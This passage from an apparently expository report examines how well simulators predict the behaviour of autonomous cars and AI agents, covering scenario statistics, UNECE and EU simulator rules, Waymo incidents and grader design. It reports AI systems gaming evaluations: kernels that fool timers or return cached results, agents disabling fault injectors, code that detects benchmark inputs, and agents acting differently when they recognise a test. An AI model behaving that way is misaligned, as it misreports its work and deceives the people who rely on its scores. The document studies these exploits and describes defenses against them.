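| Logical scenario | Share of encounters (pᵢ) | Failures within it (θᵢ) | Contribution per million encounters |
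|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitating pedestrian at a right turn | 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 100 | 2.0 |
| Other pedestrians crossing | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 |
| Everything else | about 99% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.0 |

The total is about 3.1 failures per million encounters. If the company moved the same cars to a district where pedestrians hesitate ten times as often, the rate would rise to about 21 per million, but the test results would not change.

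Within a scenario, θᵢ depends on how the parameters are sampled, as an average score does under domain randomization. Real pedestrians surely do not spread their delays evenly between 7 and 15 seconds, as Fremont's simulations did. A search for failures distorts the rate even more, since it concentrates on bad cases. Importance sampling can correct for this by weighting each test by its probability in real driving divided by its probability in testing. For example, if a search draws half of its cases from a region that accounts for 1% of real crossings, each failure in that region counts as one-fiftieth of a failure. The correction works only if the developer knows both probabilities fairly well.

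Zhao and colleagues also question whether scenario tests always find the most important faults. Suppose that a car has a single fault, which appears in only one of 100 logical scenarios, and the developer can afford 10,000 tests. They can either spread the tests evenly over the scenarios or draw them as they occur in real driving:

| Where the fault appears | Chance of finding it with 100 tests per scenario | Chance of finding it with 10,000 random encounters |
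|---|---|---|
| A rare scenario (1 in 10,000 encounters) that fails in 2% of cases | 87% | 2% |
| A common scenario (1 in 5 encounters) that fails in 0.01% of cases | 1% | 18% |

The fault in the common scenario causes ten times as many real failures, but the scenario library will almost certainly miss it. Developers can also find many faults and still miss the ones that cause more failures. The paper cites a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years on average. Fixing all of those faults would hardly have made the systems more reliable.

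These are arguments for using both kinds of test. A cluster operator could do so with fairly little effort, because incident records show roughly how often links, GPUs and storage fail. The operator could weight an agent's success rate for each kind of fault by those frequencies. But the records will undercount faults that nobody diagnosed correctly at the time, and those may be the faults people most want an agent's help with.

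### What regulators ask of a simulator

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle rules also apply in many countries outside Europe, has developed a method that relies on several kinds of evidence, or "pillars". DGITM's *Use of scenarios for safety demonstration* (2023), published by the French government, lists audits, virtual tests, track tests and tests in real conditions. A proposed worldwide regulation, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), also requires a safety case (a documented argument that the system is safe) and monitoring after the cars go into use. UN News (2026) reported the adoption in June of the first global rules for driverless systems, which require manufacturers to ensure that virtual test tools meet strict credibility criteria.

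The Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted the UN rules said the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail criteria, according to a March 2026 session report on GlobalAutoRegs. A proposed amendment from June, also listed on GlobalAutoRegs, would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain.

EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, goes into more detail. The European Commission (2026) amended other parts of the relevant annex in March 2026. In the original text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, a manufacturer that wants to use simulated results must do the following, among other things:

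- State what the simulator is for, what it assumes and where its limits lie.
- Compare it with real data in a list of validation scenarios, using measures chosen in advance, and justify the difference that it tolerates between simulated and real results.
- Find the parameters that affect the results most and calibrate them carefully.
- Estimate the uncertainty of the results and add safety margins where necessary.
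- Store every version of the simulator that produced data for certification, and be able to trace each result to its version and settings.
- Make sure that simulations with random elements can be repeated exactly.

The outcome is an "envelope", the range of uses for which the simulator may support the safety assessment. The authority examines the documents and may run its own physical tests.

The regulation sets no numerical threshold for accuracy, which is reasonable because the necessary accuracy depends on the test, as it did for robots. Steimle and colleagues therefore call results "sufficiently valid" for a purpose, never simply valid. The drawback is that the manufacturer proposes its own tolerance, and the authority may lack the expertise to challenge it.

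The validation scenarios must be sufficient to ensure that the simulator performs the same way outside them. This requirement seems impossible to satisfy fully, because no set of comparisons can establish that for a situation with a mechanism the simulator lacks, such as the damper in the robot's drawer.

Zhao and colleagues suggest a statistical test of the tolerance. The manufacturer estimates the failure rate from real scenarios and from comparable simulated ones, and accepts the simulator if it is highly confident that the two rates differ by less than a chosen amount. In their invented example, the car has 17 near-misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The confidence that the rates differ by less than two percentage points is only 83%, below the required 95%, so the simulator fails. After improvements, it produces 58 near-misses in 2,000 scenarios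 (2.9%) and just passes. The manufacturer then runs 50,000 simulations and estimates a near-miss rate of 2.83%, with a 95% interval from 2.69% to 2.98%.

That interval is easy to misread. It describes the failure rate in the simulator, while the real rate could still be a point or two higher or lower. The original real estimate of 3.4% in fact lies outside it. The test also breaks down for rare failures. If a car crashes once in a million scenarios, 500 real scenarios will almost certainly contain no crash, and a simulator in which nothing ever goes wrong would match them perfectly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and say that confidence in such a simulator has to come partly from other evidence, such as the quality of its physical models. (Methods that combine real and simulated results more efficiently, such as control variates, come up in a later section.)

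A cluster simulator could have an envelope too. Its developers might list the fault types, cluster sizes and software versions for which they have compared it with real machines, and separately report scores from tests outside that range. Recording the simulator version with each score would take almost no work and would prevent people from comparing an agent tested before a change in the simulator with one tested after it.

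### What driving simulators do well

Driving simulators are best at finding possible failures cheaply and repeating them. Developers can also replay a real incident with small changes, or check that a new software version still handles every situation that gave an earlier version trouble. None of these uses requires the car to fail as often in simulation as it does on the road. A false alarm wastes some time on the test track. However, a search may turn up many failures caused by errors in the simulator rather than the car, and a driving system tuned to a benchmark can similarly learn to exploit the benchmark's flaws.

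The newest simulators generate their scenes with AI. In February 2026, Waymo presented one based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that creates interactive environments. It produces camera images and matching readings for lidar, the laser scanner that measures distances. It can also simulate situations that Waymo's cars have rarely or never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. This should make it much easier to add unusual situations to a scenario library. However, it is hardly possible to run paired tests of such events, in simulation and on the road, to check whether the car would react to a real tornado as it does to a generated one.

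A developer also still has to think of asking for the tornado.

### What fleets met on the road

Waymo had driven many millions of miles on public roads, and far more in simulation, before each of the following cases.

In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling at an odd angle. A few minutes later, another Waymo car hit the same pickup. The company said its software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move, because it pointed in one direction and travelled in another. Waymo updated the software and recalled 444 cars.

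In December 2025, Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars because they could drive past a school bus that had stopped with its red lights flashing. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, some of them after Waymo had changed the software to prevent them. A stopped school bus is common and an obvious scenario to test, so the difficulty was presumably in the details of how the buses, lights and surrounding traffic appeared. The continued violations suggest that whatever tests Waymo ran on the first fix did not reproduce those details well enough.

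Later that month, a large power outage in San Francisco disabled traffic lights, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets and added to the congestion. The cars were designed to treat an intersection with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, and according to the company, they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But they sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited too long for an answer. Waymo said it had introduced these checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller and would adapt them to its current size.

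Waymo does not appear to have published which of these situations it had simulated beforehand, so we cannot tell whether its simulator lacked them, represented them wrongly or showed a problem that nobody acted on. The cases show that simulation, track tests and road experience together left serious problems undiscovered or unsolved.

They also support the regulators' emphasis on monitoring. EU Regulation 2022/1426 requires manufacturers to report safety-critical events without delay and to include newly identified safety-relevant scenarios in their yearly reports. Each incident can then become an entry in the scenario library.

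### When many units fail together

Two of these cases involved correlated failure, in which many units fail together for a shared reason. Unlike human drivers, who make different mistakes at different times, cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same situation, as the two that hit the towed pickup did.

An average failure rate does not show whether cars fail independently or all at once. Suppose that each of 1,000 cars gets stuck on one day in 1,000. If the cars fail independently, about one is stuck on a typical day, and the chance of ten or more being stuck on the same day is about one in ten million. If they all get stuck together on one day in 1,000, each car has the same failure rate, but the whole fleet blocks the streets that day.

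The outage added a second mechanism, competition for a shared resource, the remote operators. If each of 1,000 cars asks for help once every two hours and each request takes a minute to answer, nine operators can just about keep up, and a company with 20 would seem well prepared. If every car then starts asking once every ten minutes, the company needs 100 operators, and with 20 the backlog grows by 4,800 requests an hour. A test of a single car would not show this, however accurate the simulator, because the operator in the test would always answer promptly.

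Both mechanisms exist in clusters. Competition for a shared resource overloaded the storage on Lablup's cluster. A company might also use copies of one agent to run 50 clusters. If an update changes the format of a log on all of them, every copy may misread the log in the same hour, remove healthy machines and use up the shared stock of spares. If the agents need human approval before they remove a machine, one engineer on duty at night may receive 50 requests within that hour.

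Most tests of agents present one incident at a time, with unlimited spare machines and the full attention of any simulated human. A better test would run many incidents at once and make them share storage, spare machines and a realistic number of people. Its results would include both the average success rate and the largest number of clusters down at the same time. This would take little effort in a computed model, since queues and stocks of spares are much easier to simulate than the logs of a failing GPU.

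## How optimized systems exploit errors in a simulator

Exploitation means scoring well by relying on a simulator artifact, whether or not the agent intends to. The robots that took shortcuts by sliding along Habitat's walls did this. Such cases are common because training and selection favour anything that raises the score, including errors that an agent would otherwise encounter only by chance. An agent can exploit the simulated physics, the scoring rule, the instrument that measures the result or the equipment used to set up the test.

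### Errors in the physics

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand stories from researchers who let programs or virtual creatures evolve. The stories were chosen as the best of 90 submissions, so they show what can happen but not how often it does.

Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures that swam at impossible speeds by quickly twitching small parts of their bodies. His simulator used the Euler method, which advances in short time steps and treats speeds and forces as constant within each step. For a mass on a spring, the simplest version of this method multiplies the energy by 1 + (ωΔt)² at every step, where ω is the oscillation frequency in radians per second and Δt is the step length. Over 100 steps, the energy grows by 1% if ωΔt is 0.01, which is too little to notice, but by 170% if ωΔt is 0.1. Fast twitching therefore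 gave the creatures extra energy through the simulator's error.

In a later project, the simulator saved computing time by using longer time steps for soft robots with fewer cells. Evolution exploited this by producing robots with very few cells. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps, the simulator pushed them back out, and the robots vibrated their way across the floor. In OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiments, seekers learned to stand on a box and ride it to the hiders, because the simulator let them push themselves along even when they weren't touching the floor.

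The most worrying case involves a system for braking aircraft as they land on a carrier. An evolutionary algorithm almost immediately produced controllers with nearly perfect scores. They applied a force so large that the computer couldn't store the number, which rolled over to zero. The simulator therefore recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot, and gave the best score to one of the most destructive actions available.

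Some strange behaviour is physically realistic. Sims scored creatures by their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds, hoping they would learn to walk, but they became tall, rigid towers that fell over. A real tower would also fall, so the fault was in the scoring rule. Sims fixed it by letting the creatures settle before measuring their speed.

### Errors in the scoring rule

CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, has a public leaderboard on which a car's score was the percentage of the route it completed times a penalty factor. The factor started at 1 and shrank with each infraction, for example by half for hitting a pedestrian. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out what this implies for long routes. If infractions multiply the factor by I per kilometre on average, a car that completes a share x of a route of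 L kilometres can expect a score of about

DS(x) = 100 · x · I^(xL)

The first part grows steadily with distance, but the second shrinks exponentially. The score peaks after 1/ln(1/I) kilometres, however long the route is. For their own car, I was about 0.43, so the best distance was 1.18 km. On a 10.3 km route, stopping there would give about 4.2 points, and driving to the end would give about 0.02. Finishing such a route gives the best score only if I is at least 0.907.

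The team programmed its car to stop after about 1.5 km and compared the results on 20 long test routes:

| | Route completed | Penalty factor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps driving | 68.53% | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Stops early | 11.47% | 0.43 | 5.10 |

Stopping early multiplied the score by five without improving the driving. On the leaderboard's secret routes, the best entry in Zimmerlin and colleagues' comparison completed only 18.1% of the distance. They infer that all the high-scoring entries stopped early in some way, although some cars may have got stuck.

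The leaderboard's organizers at CARLA confirmed that participants were looking for the best moment to stop, and they changed the rule from March 2025. According to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the penalty factor is now

P = 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼnⱼ)

where nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j and cⱼ is their weight, which is 1 for hitting a pedestrian. If infractions come at a steady rate, the score now rises all the way to the end of the route. Stopping can still pay when the hard part lies ahead. A car that has driven half the route without an infraction has 50 points, and if it then hits two pedestrians before the finish, it ends with 33. (A real car that expected to hit two pedestrians ought to stop, of course.)

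A cluster benchmark that multiplied an agent's score by a penalty for each wrong command would have the same flaw as the old rule. An agent might get its best score by solving the first few incidents and ignoring the rest.

### Errors in the measuring instrument

An agent that writes the code being timed can often influence the timer, so measured speed may not be objective. KernelBench is a set of 250 problems in which a language model writes kernels, small programs that run on a GPU. The kernels must produce the same results as PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, but faster. The original timer measured only work in the GPU's main stream, a queue that the GPU processes in order.

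*CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on these problems with the measured speedup as its reward. In an early version, 82 of the 250 generated programs moved work to streams that the timer didn't wait for, so it stopped while the GPU was still calculating, and the overall speedup appeared to be 18-fold. Li and colleagues then made the timer wait for all the streams. Users on GitHub found a different trick, in which a program returned an empty placeholder and did the calculation only after the timer had stopped, when the correctness check read the result.

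*SOL-ExecBench* shows how varied these exploits are. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) compares kernels with the limits of the hardware, and its checks rejected 589 submissions by AI agents, or 14.5% of the total. The most common reasons were:

| Exploit | Submissions |
|---|---|
| Calculating with less numerical precision than the task required | 259 (6.4%) |
| Overriding the functions that measure time | 134 (3.3%) |
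| Moving work to streams that the timer did not watch | 100 (2.5%) |
| Storing correct results and returning them during the timed runs | 67 (1.6%) |

An unfair baseline may distort a benchmark more than exploits do. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) retested kernels from seven language models. The average speedup of the best model, GPT-5.5, fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were on average slower than PyTorch. Much of the drop came from turning on a PyTorch setting that KernelBench had left off, which makes matrix multiplication much faster on recent GPUs with very little loss of accuracy. With the setting off, a model could appear to beat PyTorch just by using the same feature in its own code.

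The rest came from stricter tests of correctness. One of GPT-5.5's kernels was supposed to replace negative numbers with zero but returned the data unchanged. It passed because the original test data contained no negative numbers, and its reported speedup was 374. On the simplest problems, stricter tests alone reduced GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.37 to 1.17. On the middle level, the fairer comparison reduced it from 1.67 to 0.88, and the stricter tests then reduced it slightly further, to 0.85.

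An agent that runs a cluster will often also have some control over its monitoring. A grader has the same weakness as KernelBench's timer if it reads the recovery time from a log the agent can edit or counts a silenced alert as a recovery.

### Errors in the test apparatus

One story that Lehman and colleagues collected is about GenProg, which repairs faulty software by evolution. In one experiment, the test compared each candidate program's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the test, with nothing left to compare, gave every candidate a perfect score.

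Operations benchmarks have had similar openings. Clark and colleagues describe two problems in AIOpsLab and ITBench, earlier benchmarks that also test agents on live cloud software. This software runs on Kubernetes, which manages programs in small units called pods. Both benchmarks ran their fault injectors as recognizable pods, so an agent could find an injector and disable it. In ITBench, a simple loop that restarted pods could also pass 8 of 18 repair tasks, because it cleared the alert without fixing the defect. (Clark and colleagues credit this figure to an earlier paper on Stratus, an agent for operating cloud software.)

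Neither way of passing would fix a degraded network link on a real cluster. The link has no injector to switch off, and it would still be degraded after a restart, so the alert may clear while the job reloads and come back when training resumes. Each such restart on 512 GPUs would cost about $2,300 to $3,000 in loading time and lost progress, given Lablup's loading times and checkpoint intervals and the H100 prices quoted earlier.

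An agent is not always to blame for stopping the fault injector. Many benchmarks use chaos-engineering tools to inject symptoms such as killed pods or dropped packets. If nothing else is broken, the only possible repair is to stop the tool. Clark and colleagues found that 6 of ITBench's 36 operations scenarios work this way. An agent that traces dropped packets to the tool and stops it has arguably done the task well, but that skill is useless on a cluster without an injector.

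### Defenses

SREGym, the benchmark by Clark and colleagues, addresses these problems in three ways. It injects real defects where possible, such as a wrong network port or faulty application code, so the agent has something to find and fix. It hides the injectors behind a proxy that the agent cannot see. Its graders check the live system, rather than alerts, for the fault and for signs of health, such as whether users' requests succeed.

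For the stalled 512-GPU job, a comparable grader would check that the machine with the bad link is out of service, that healthy machines are still in use, and that training steps keep finishing at normal speed for some time. The last check matters because some problems return after the job seems to have recovered.

An injected fault is realistic only at the level where it is injected. SREGym imitates a failing disk by making the operating system return errors when programs read files. The disk's own health records would presumably still look normal, so an agent that sensibly checked them could be misled.

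Counting interventions against an agent discourages blanket restarts even when the grader cannot determine why a restart worked. *SRE-Marathon* lets agents read data without penalty but counts restarts and other interventions towards a measure of risk. To run the riskiest commands, an agent must also cite an incident it has already reported.

*Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) avoids the problem more radically by replaying recorded answers to the agent's queries and grading only its diagnosis. The agent has no injector to disable and nothing to restart, and it cannot access the stored recordings.

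Some defenses in GPU benchmarks would also suit simulated clusters. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) puts each generated kernel into a complete AI system and times the whole workload. Later calculations use the kernel's output immediately, so stale results soon make the system's answers wrong. The timer and accuracy check run in separate processes that the kernel cannot reach. *Kevin* (2025) fixed a subtler error in KernelBench by running the tested program before the correct one. In the original order, the tested program could receive the same piece of memory with the right answers still in it, and could pass after calculating only part of the result.

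A grader for a simulated cluster should likewise run where the agent has no access, and developers should wipe the environment between attempts.

### What changes with language-model agents

A language-model agent can find an exploit in a single session, whereas evolved creatures find one by chance over many generations. The agent can read the test code, look at the running processes and work out what the grader checks. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports that coding agents with a full view of the project sometimes claimed speedups of more than 1,000 times by returning stored results.

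In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents exploit an evaluation without being asked to. They gave 17 language models up to 38 tasks each, with one session per task and an ordinary instruction to reach a target score. Another model read the full record of each session and judged whether the agent had exploited the evaluation.

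Agents did so in 2.9% of sessions where they had to build a specific artifact, such as a fast program, but in 30.5% of sessions on open-ended research tasks. Every model did it on at least three tasks. The task made much more difference than the model, which suggests that redesigning a test may help more than choosing another agent. Diagnosing an incident, repairing it and then reporting success is probably closer to the open-ended tasks, since the agent controls much of the evidence.

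Huang and colleagues could identify when the exploit began in 51 sessions. The median starting point was 71% of the way through the session. In 27 of these sessions, the exploit followed something the agent had seen, such as exposed answers or a lax scoring rule. In the other 24, it arose from the agent's recorded reasoning. The late start fits the idea that agents often try the intended task first and exploit the grader when they fall short, but the study doesn't establish this.

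A separate problem is that optimized systems can recognize a test, which does not require a language model or even intelligence. In another of Lehman's stories, Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to reproduce faster, so he measured each mutant in an isolated environment and eliminated the fast ones. The organisms evolved to recognize the inputs used in that environment and did not reproduce there, so they passed and then reproduced quickly elsewhere. Varying the inputs helped only partly. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking how fast the organisms reproduced in their normal environment.

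A program written by a language model can contain the same kind of check. GPT-5.5's kernel checked the dimensions of its data, returned the data unchanged if they exactly matched those used in the benchmark, and otherwise did the calculation properly. Zhang and colleagues point out that a test with different dimensions would have missed the exploit.

An agent on a simulated cluster might notice that no users are complaining, that the machines have no history before today, or that the fault began just as its session did. If it concludes that nothing real is at stake, it may take risks it would avoid in production. It could also be more careful than usual because it expects somebody to review its actions. In either case, its score would be a poor guide to its behaviour on the real cluster, even if the simulator reproduced every machine perfectly. More realistic history and background activity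 should reduce the problem, and paired tests can measure how much remains.

### Training, selection and reasoning

An exploit can come from training, from selection among many agents, or from an agent's own reasoning, and the remedy depends on the source.

Training can reinforce an exploit. In the CUDA-L1 experiment, each artificially fast program increased the probability that the model would write similar ones. Changing the instructions was not enough to stop the timing exploit, so Li and colleagues had to repair the timer. They also limited how much any single high reward could influence training and used a second model to inspect programs whose reward jumped suddenly. A model that has already learned an exploit may need to be retrained from an earlier version.

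Keeping only the best of several attempts can reward exploits that no agent was trained to find or was trying to find. Suppose 3% of attempts happen to benefit from a simulator artifact, and these always get the highest score. The winner will have benefited from the artifact 14% of the time if a tester keeps the best of five attempts, and 95% of the time if the tester keeps the best of 100. This is a more extreme version of the simulation optimization bias, so the winner also needs a new test.

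An agent's reasoning can produce an exploit without any training on the benchmark or any competing attempts. Instructions seem more likely to help in this case. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* adds rules against such shortcuts to every agent's first instructions. Huang and colleagues did not test whether forbidding exploits reduces them, so it is unclear how much such rules help.

These causes often combine. A company may train a model on simulated incidents, let it reason about the test, and then release the version with the highest score.

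### Which artifacts do harm

Most artifacts have no effect on an agent's score, so developers don't need to fix every one. Some apparent exploits are legitimate. Programmers routinely tune GPU code to data of a fixed size, so Zhang and colleagues allowed this. When two language models both flagged six fast kernels as suspicious, a manual review found that two of the six had used only this technique. Restarting a service is likewise often the right response to a hung process, and a benchmark that banned restarts would be less realistic.

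A practical way to test whether an artifact is harmful is to remove it and run the agent again on the same incidents. If the score barely changes, the artifact can stay. *KernelBench-Verified* checked two artifacts, the slow comparison and the lenient tests, by scoring the same kernels with neither corrected, with each corrected separately and with both corrected. This showed that the lenient tests mattered much more on the simplest problems than on those at the middle level.

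A developer can run this test on an agent by rescoring its recorded runs or by having it try the incidents again. The two versions answer different questions. Suppose an agent solves 80% of incidents on a simulated cluster where restarts are instant. If the developer adds a realistic restart time to the recorded runs and counts those that took too long as failures, the rate might fall to 30%. The drop shows how much the original score relied on instant restarts. If the agent then tries the incidents again and can see how long restarts take, it might solve 70%. That would mean it already had the diagnostic skill but didn't need it in the first test.

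A drop in the score shows exploitation only if the real system lacks the removed feature and the drop is larger than chance would explain. If the developer hides the error counters on the network links, for example, the agent may do worse only because it has lost information that a real cluster would provide. With 50 incidents in each version and success rates around 75%, the standard error of the difference is about 9 points if the runs are independent.

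The main weakness of this test is that somebody must first suspect the artifact. Li and colleagues write that exploits are discovered only during training. Implausibly good results are a warning, as with the aircraft brakes and the 374-fold speedup, and known physical limits make them easier to spot. For instance, an agent that restores training faster than the storage could load a checkpoint has found an error in the simulator. An artifact that adds only five points to every score will be much harder to notice.

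## Transfer from simulated to real computer systems

The closest evidence for simulated clusters comes from software that manages networks and data centres, which engineers often develop in a simulator before running it on the real system. The results vary a lot. In a large trial of video streaming, an algorithm trained on an emulated network did very badly with real viewers. But Google developed a scheduling rule in simulation and has used it across its data centres for more than a year.

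### A randomized trial of video streaming

Streaming services split a video into pieces a few seconds long and store each piece at several levels of compression. An algorithm then picks a version of each piece to send. A less compressed version looks better but takes longer to arrive, and playback stalls if it arrives too late. The connection speed keeps changing, so the algorithm has to estimate it.

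Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2019), in *Learning in situ*, compared five such algorithms on Puffer, a free website they built to stream six US television channels. Puffer assigned each visit to an algorithm at random and did not tell viewers which one they had. The main experiment ran for about seven months in 2019 and covered 458,801 streams to 44,907 internet addresses, or 8.5 years of video.

One of the five was Pensieve, a neural network that had learned by trial and error in a simulator. Another was the researchers' own algorithm, Fugu, which tries to maximize the following score over the next five pieces:

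Q − λ|Q − Q′| − μ · max(T − B, 0)

Q is the picture quality of a piece, Q′ the quality of the piece before it, T the time the piece takes to arrive, and B the seconds of video that the viewer's browser has in reserve. The researchers set λ to 1 and μ to 100, so stalls count far more heavily than changes in quality. Fugu has every value here except T, so its neural network only has to predict T and could be trained on Puffer's own records of how long earlier pieces took. Pensieve's network makes the whole decision, and records do not show what would have happened after a different decision. It therefore had to be trained in an environment that responds to its choices, which the simulator provided.

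| Algorithm | Method | Time stalled | Picture quality | Variation in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | Plans ahead with a predictor trained on Puffer's data | 0.12% | 16.9 dB | 0.68 dB |
| Pensieve | Neural network trained in simulation | 0.17% | 16.5 dB | 0.97 dB |
| BBA | Simple rule based on the video in reserve | 0.19% | 16.8 dB | 1.03 dB |
| MPC-HM | Plans ahead from the last five measured speeds | 0.25% | 16.8 dB | 0.72 dB |
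| RobustMPC-HM | More cautious version of MPC-HM | 0.10% | 16.2 dB | 0.90 dB |

Picture quality here means SSIM, a measure of how closely the compressed picture matches the original. Fugu stalled about 29% less than Pensieve and had a better picture. Only RobustMPC-HM stalled less than Fugu, and it had the worst picture of all. Pensieve did not clearly beat even BBA, the simplest of the five, because its picture was worse and the difference in stalls was within the margin of error. Pensieve did stall less than BBA on slow connections, which accounted for 16% of viewing time but 82% of stalls, but its picture there was considerably worse.

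The margins of error were large because only 3% of the streams stalled at all, and a few very bad connections can change an algorithm's average. Even with about 1.7 years of video for each algorithm, the 95% confidence interval for its stall rate extended 10% to 17% on either side. Yan and colleagues estimate that reliably distinguishing two algorithms that differ by 15% takes about two years of video. Earlier studies had reported improvements of about that size based on recorded network speeds or on hours or days of real streaming.

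The comparison was also somewhat unfair to Pensieve. It was designed for a high data rate rather than a good picture, and the researchers could not give it the size and quality of each piece of video, which the other algorithms used. Its mediocre result may be due as much to this missing information as to its training in simulation.

### The same algorithm trained in an emulator

A second experiment isolates the effect of the training data much better because it used the same planning method and type of neural network as the ordinary Fugu. Yan and colleagues trained this version in an emulator, which runs real software over an imitated network. They connected a copy of the Puffer server to 12 automated browsers, giving each connection a fixed delay of 40 milliseconds and a speed that followed recordings of US home broadband.

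Between January and April 2019, Puffer assigned real viewers to this version or to another algorithm, for a total of 45,695 streams. This version did worse than every other algorithm in the test, and Yan and colleagues call its performance "horrible". The broadband recordings may have differed too much from Puffer viewers' connections, or the emulator may have simplified how a connection behaves. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

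The emulator also poorly predicted how the other algorithms would perform. In emulation, nearly all of them lay along a single trade-off between stalls and picture quality, with Pensieve stalling least and MPC-HM delivering the best picture. With real viewers, MPC-HM stalled the most, and Fugu did well on both measures. An emulator can remove chance from a comparison by running two algorithms under identical conditions, so researchers can easily become very confident in a ranking that does not hold on the real network.

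The real data did not have to be very recent. A version of Fugu trained in February showed no significant disadvantage in August against one retrained every day. Because this test had only about 120 days of video per version, the researchers estimated that it could probably detect only differences of 35% or more. The emulator-trained version fell short by much more than that.

Developers can also calibrate an emulator to a real network. Pantheon, an earlier project with some of the same researchers, did this for congestion control, the rules by which a sender decides how fast to transmit. Its emulators have a few settings, such as a link's speed, delay and loss rate. A search adjusts these until several known algorithms achieve about the same speed and delay as on a real path. Yan and colleagues expect such methods to help, but they think no one can yet emulate the full diversity of internet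 connections.

A developer could calibrate a simulated cluster the same way, by running a few agents on real machines and adjusting the simulator until it reproduces their scores. The simulator could still be wrong for an agent that behaves differently, as could one fitted to operators' logs. Calibrating to scores could also hide two errors that happen to cancel for the agents used in calibration.

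### Why replaying a recording can mislead

Many simulators replay a recording, or trace, of real conditions. The replay is accurate as long as the agent's actions would not have changed those conditions. In video streaming, the agent's actions would have changed them, because the measured speed of a connection depends on the size of the file the agent requests.

Suppose every piece takes 0.2 seconds to start arriving and then downloads at 10 megabits per second. An algorithm that requests a one-megabit piece waits 0.3 seconds, so the trace records a speed of 3.3 megabits per second. If a developer uses this trace to test an algorithm that requests a ten-megabit piece, the simulator applies the recorded speed and predicts a wait of 3 seconds, but the piece would really arrive after 1.2 seconds. The simulator predicts stalls that would never happen, and it underrates any algorithm that requests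 larger pieces than the one that made the recording. A longer recording from the same algorithm would contain the same bias.

Data from a randomized trial can help remove this bias. Because Puffer assigned viewers to algorithms at random, each algorithm handled about the same mix of good and bad connections. Any systematic difference between the speeds recorded under two algorithms must come from their choices. CausalSim, a later method for simulating from traces, uses this similarity between groups to estimate the underlying condition of each connection and then predict how it would have responded to a different choice.

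The same bias affects recorded cluster incidents. If the original operator removed a machine after ten minutes, all later telemetry reflects that decision. If an agent instead removes a different machine after five minutes, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. A replay can still test whether the agent reads the first ten minutes correctly, but not whether its repair works.

Operators also don't choose their actions at random. If they restart a job only when an incident looks serious, restarts may coincide with long outages in their records, and a simulator fitted to those records could teach an agent to avoid restarting. Few companies would randomize repairs during a serious outage, but they could randomize minor decisions, such as which of two equally suspect machines to test first.

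### A scheduling rule for Google's data centres

AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) is a Google DeepMind coding agent that evolves programs much as roboticists evolved controllers, except that language models propose the changes. An automatic test scores each version. Google used AlphaEvolve to improve Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in its data centres. For Borg, the test was a simulator of those data centres that used records of real workloads.

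It addressed the problem of stranded resources, as VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* explains. Resources are stranded when a machine has run out of one kind, such as memory, but still has plenty of another. Suppose one machine has ten processors and 10 GB of memory free, and a second has ten processors and 40 GB. A job that needs two processors and 10 GB fits on either, but on the first it would use up the memory and leave eight processors that no other job could use. The second is therefore usually the better choice.

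AlphaEvolve found a simple rule for making such choices. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the rule had been in use for over a year and recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources on average. Google does not appear to have published the gain that the simulator predicted, so the size of the gap between simulated and real performance is unknown. Companies have less reason to announce rules that worked in simulation and then failed on real systems, so this success is weak evidence of how often such transfers work.

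Several features of the task made transfer easier. The rule was short and readable, so engineers could check how it would behave and whether it relied on a quirk of the simulator before they deployed it. The simulator used records from the system where the rule would run, whereas the emulator-trained Fugu learned from other people's connections. The rule also only influences where a job goes, and a bad choice usually wastes some capacity without causing an outage.

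The most important feature is probably that the simulated quantity is easy to calculate correctly. If a machine has 40 GB free and a job reserves 10 GB, 30 GB remain, both in the simulator and in reality. No comparably simple calculation predicts how a stalled training job will respond to a restart. An agent that diagnoses incidents also makes open-ended decisions that nobody can read in advance as a short rule, and it may have few recorded incidents to learn from. The Borg result is therefore good evidence for simulating job placement but much weaker evidence for simulating repairs.

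### Predicting a cost and ranking the options

Few projects publish results from the same workload on both a simulated cluster and a real one. *Eva* (Chang and Venkataraman, 2025) does so for a scheduler that rents machines from Amazon's cloud. The scheduler puts several jobs on one machine when that costs less than renting a machine for each, and it accounts for the slowdown when jobs compete for shared hardware.

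The simulator runs Eva's real scheduling code but replaces the cloud with a model based on measurements. It includes, for example, the time to set up a rented machine, which averaged 190 seconds over 126 machines. It also includes the slowdown for each pair of job types, which reached 36%. The researchers ran the same 32 jobs under five schedulers, on real machines and in the simulator:

| Scheduler | Real cost | Simulated cost | Error |
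|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | $123.03 | $123.78 | +0.6% |
| Owl | $143.75 | $146.84 | +2.2% |
| Stratus | $145.76 | $152.94 | +4.9% |
| Synergy | $145.80 | $141.17 | −3.2% |
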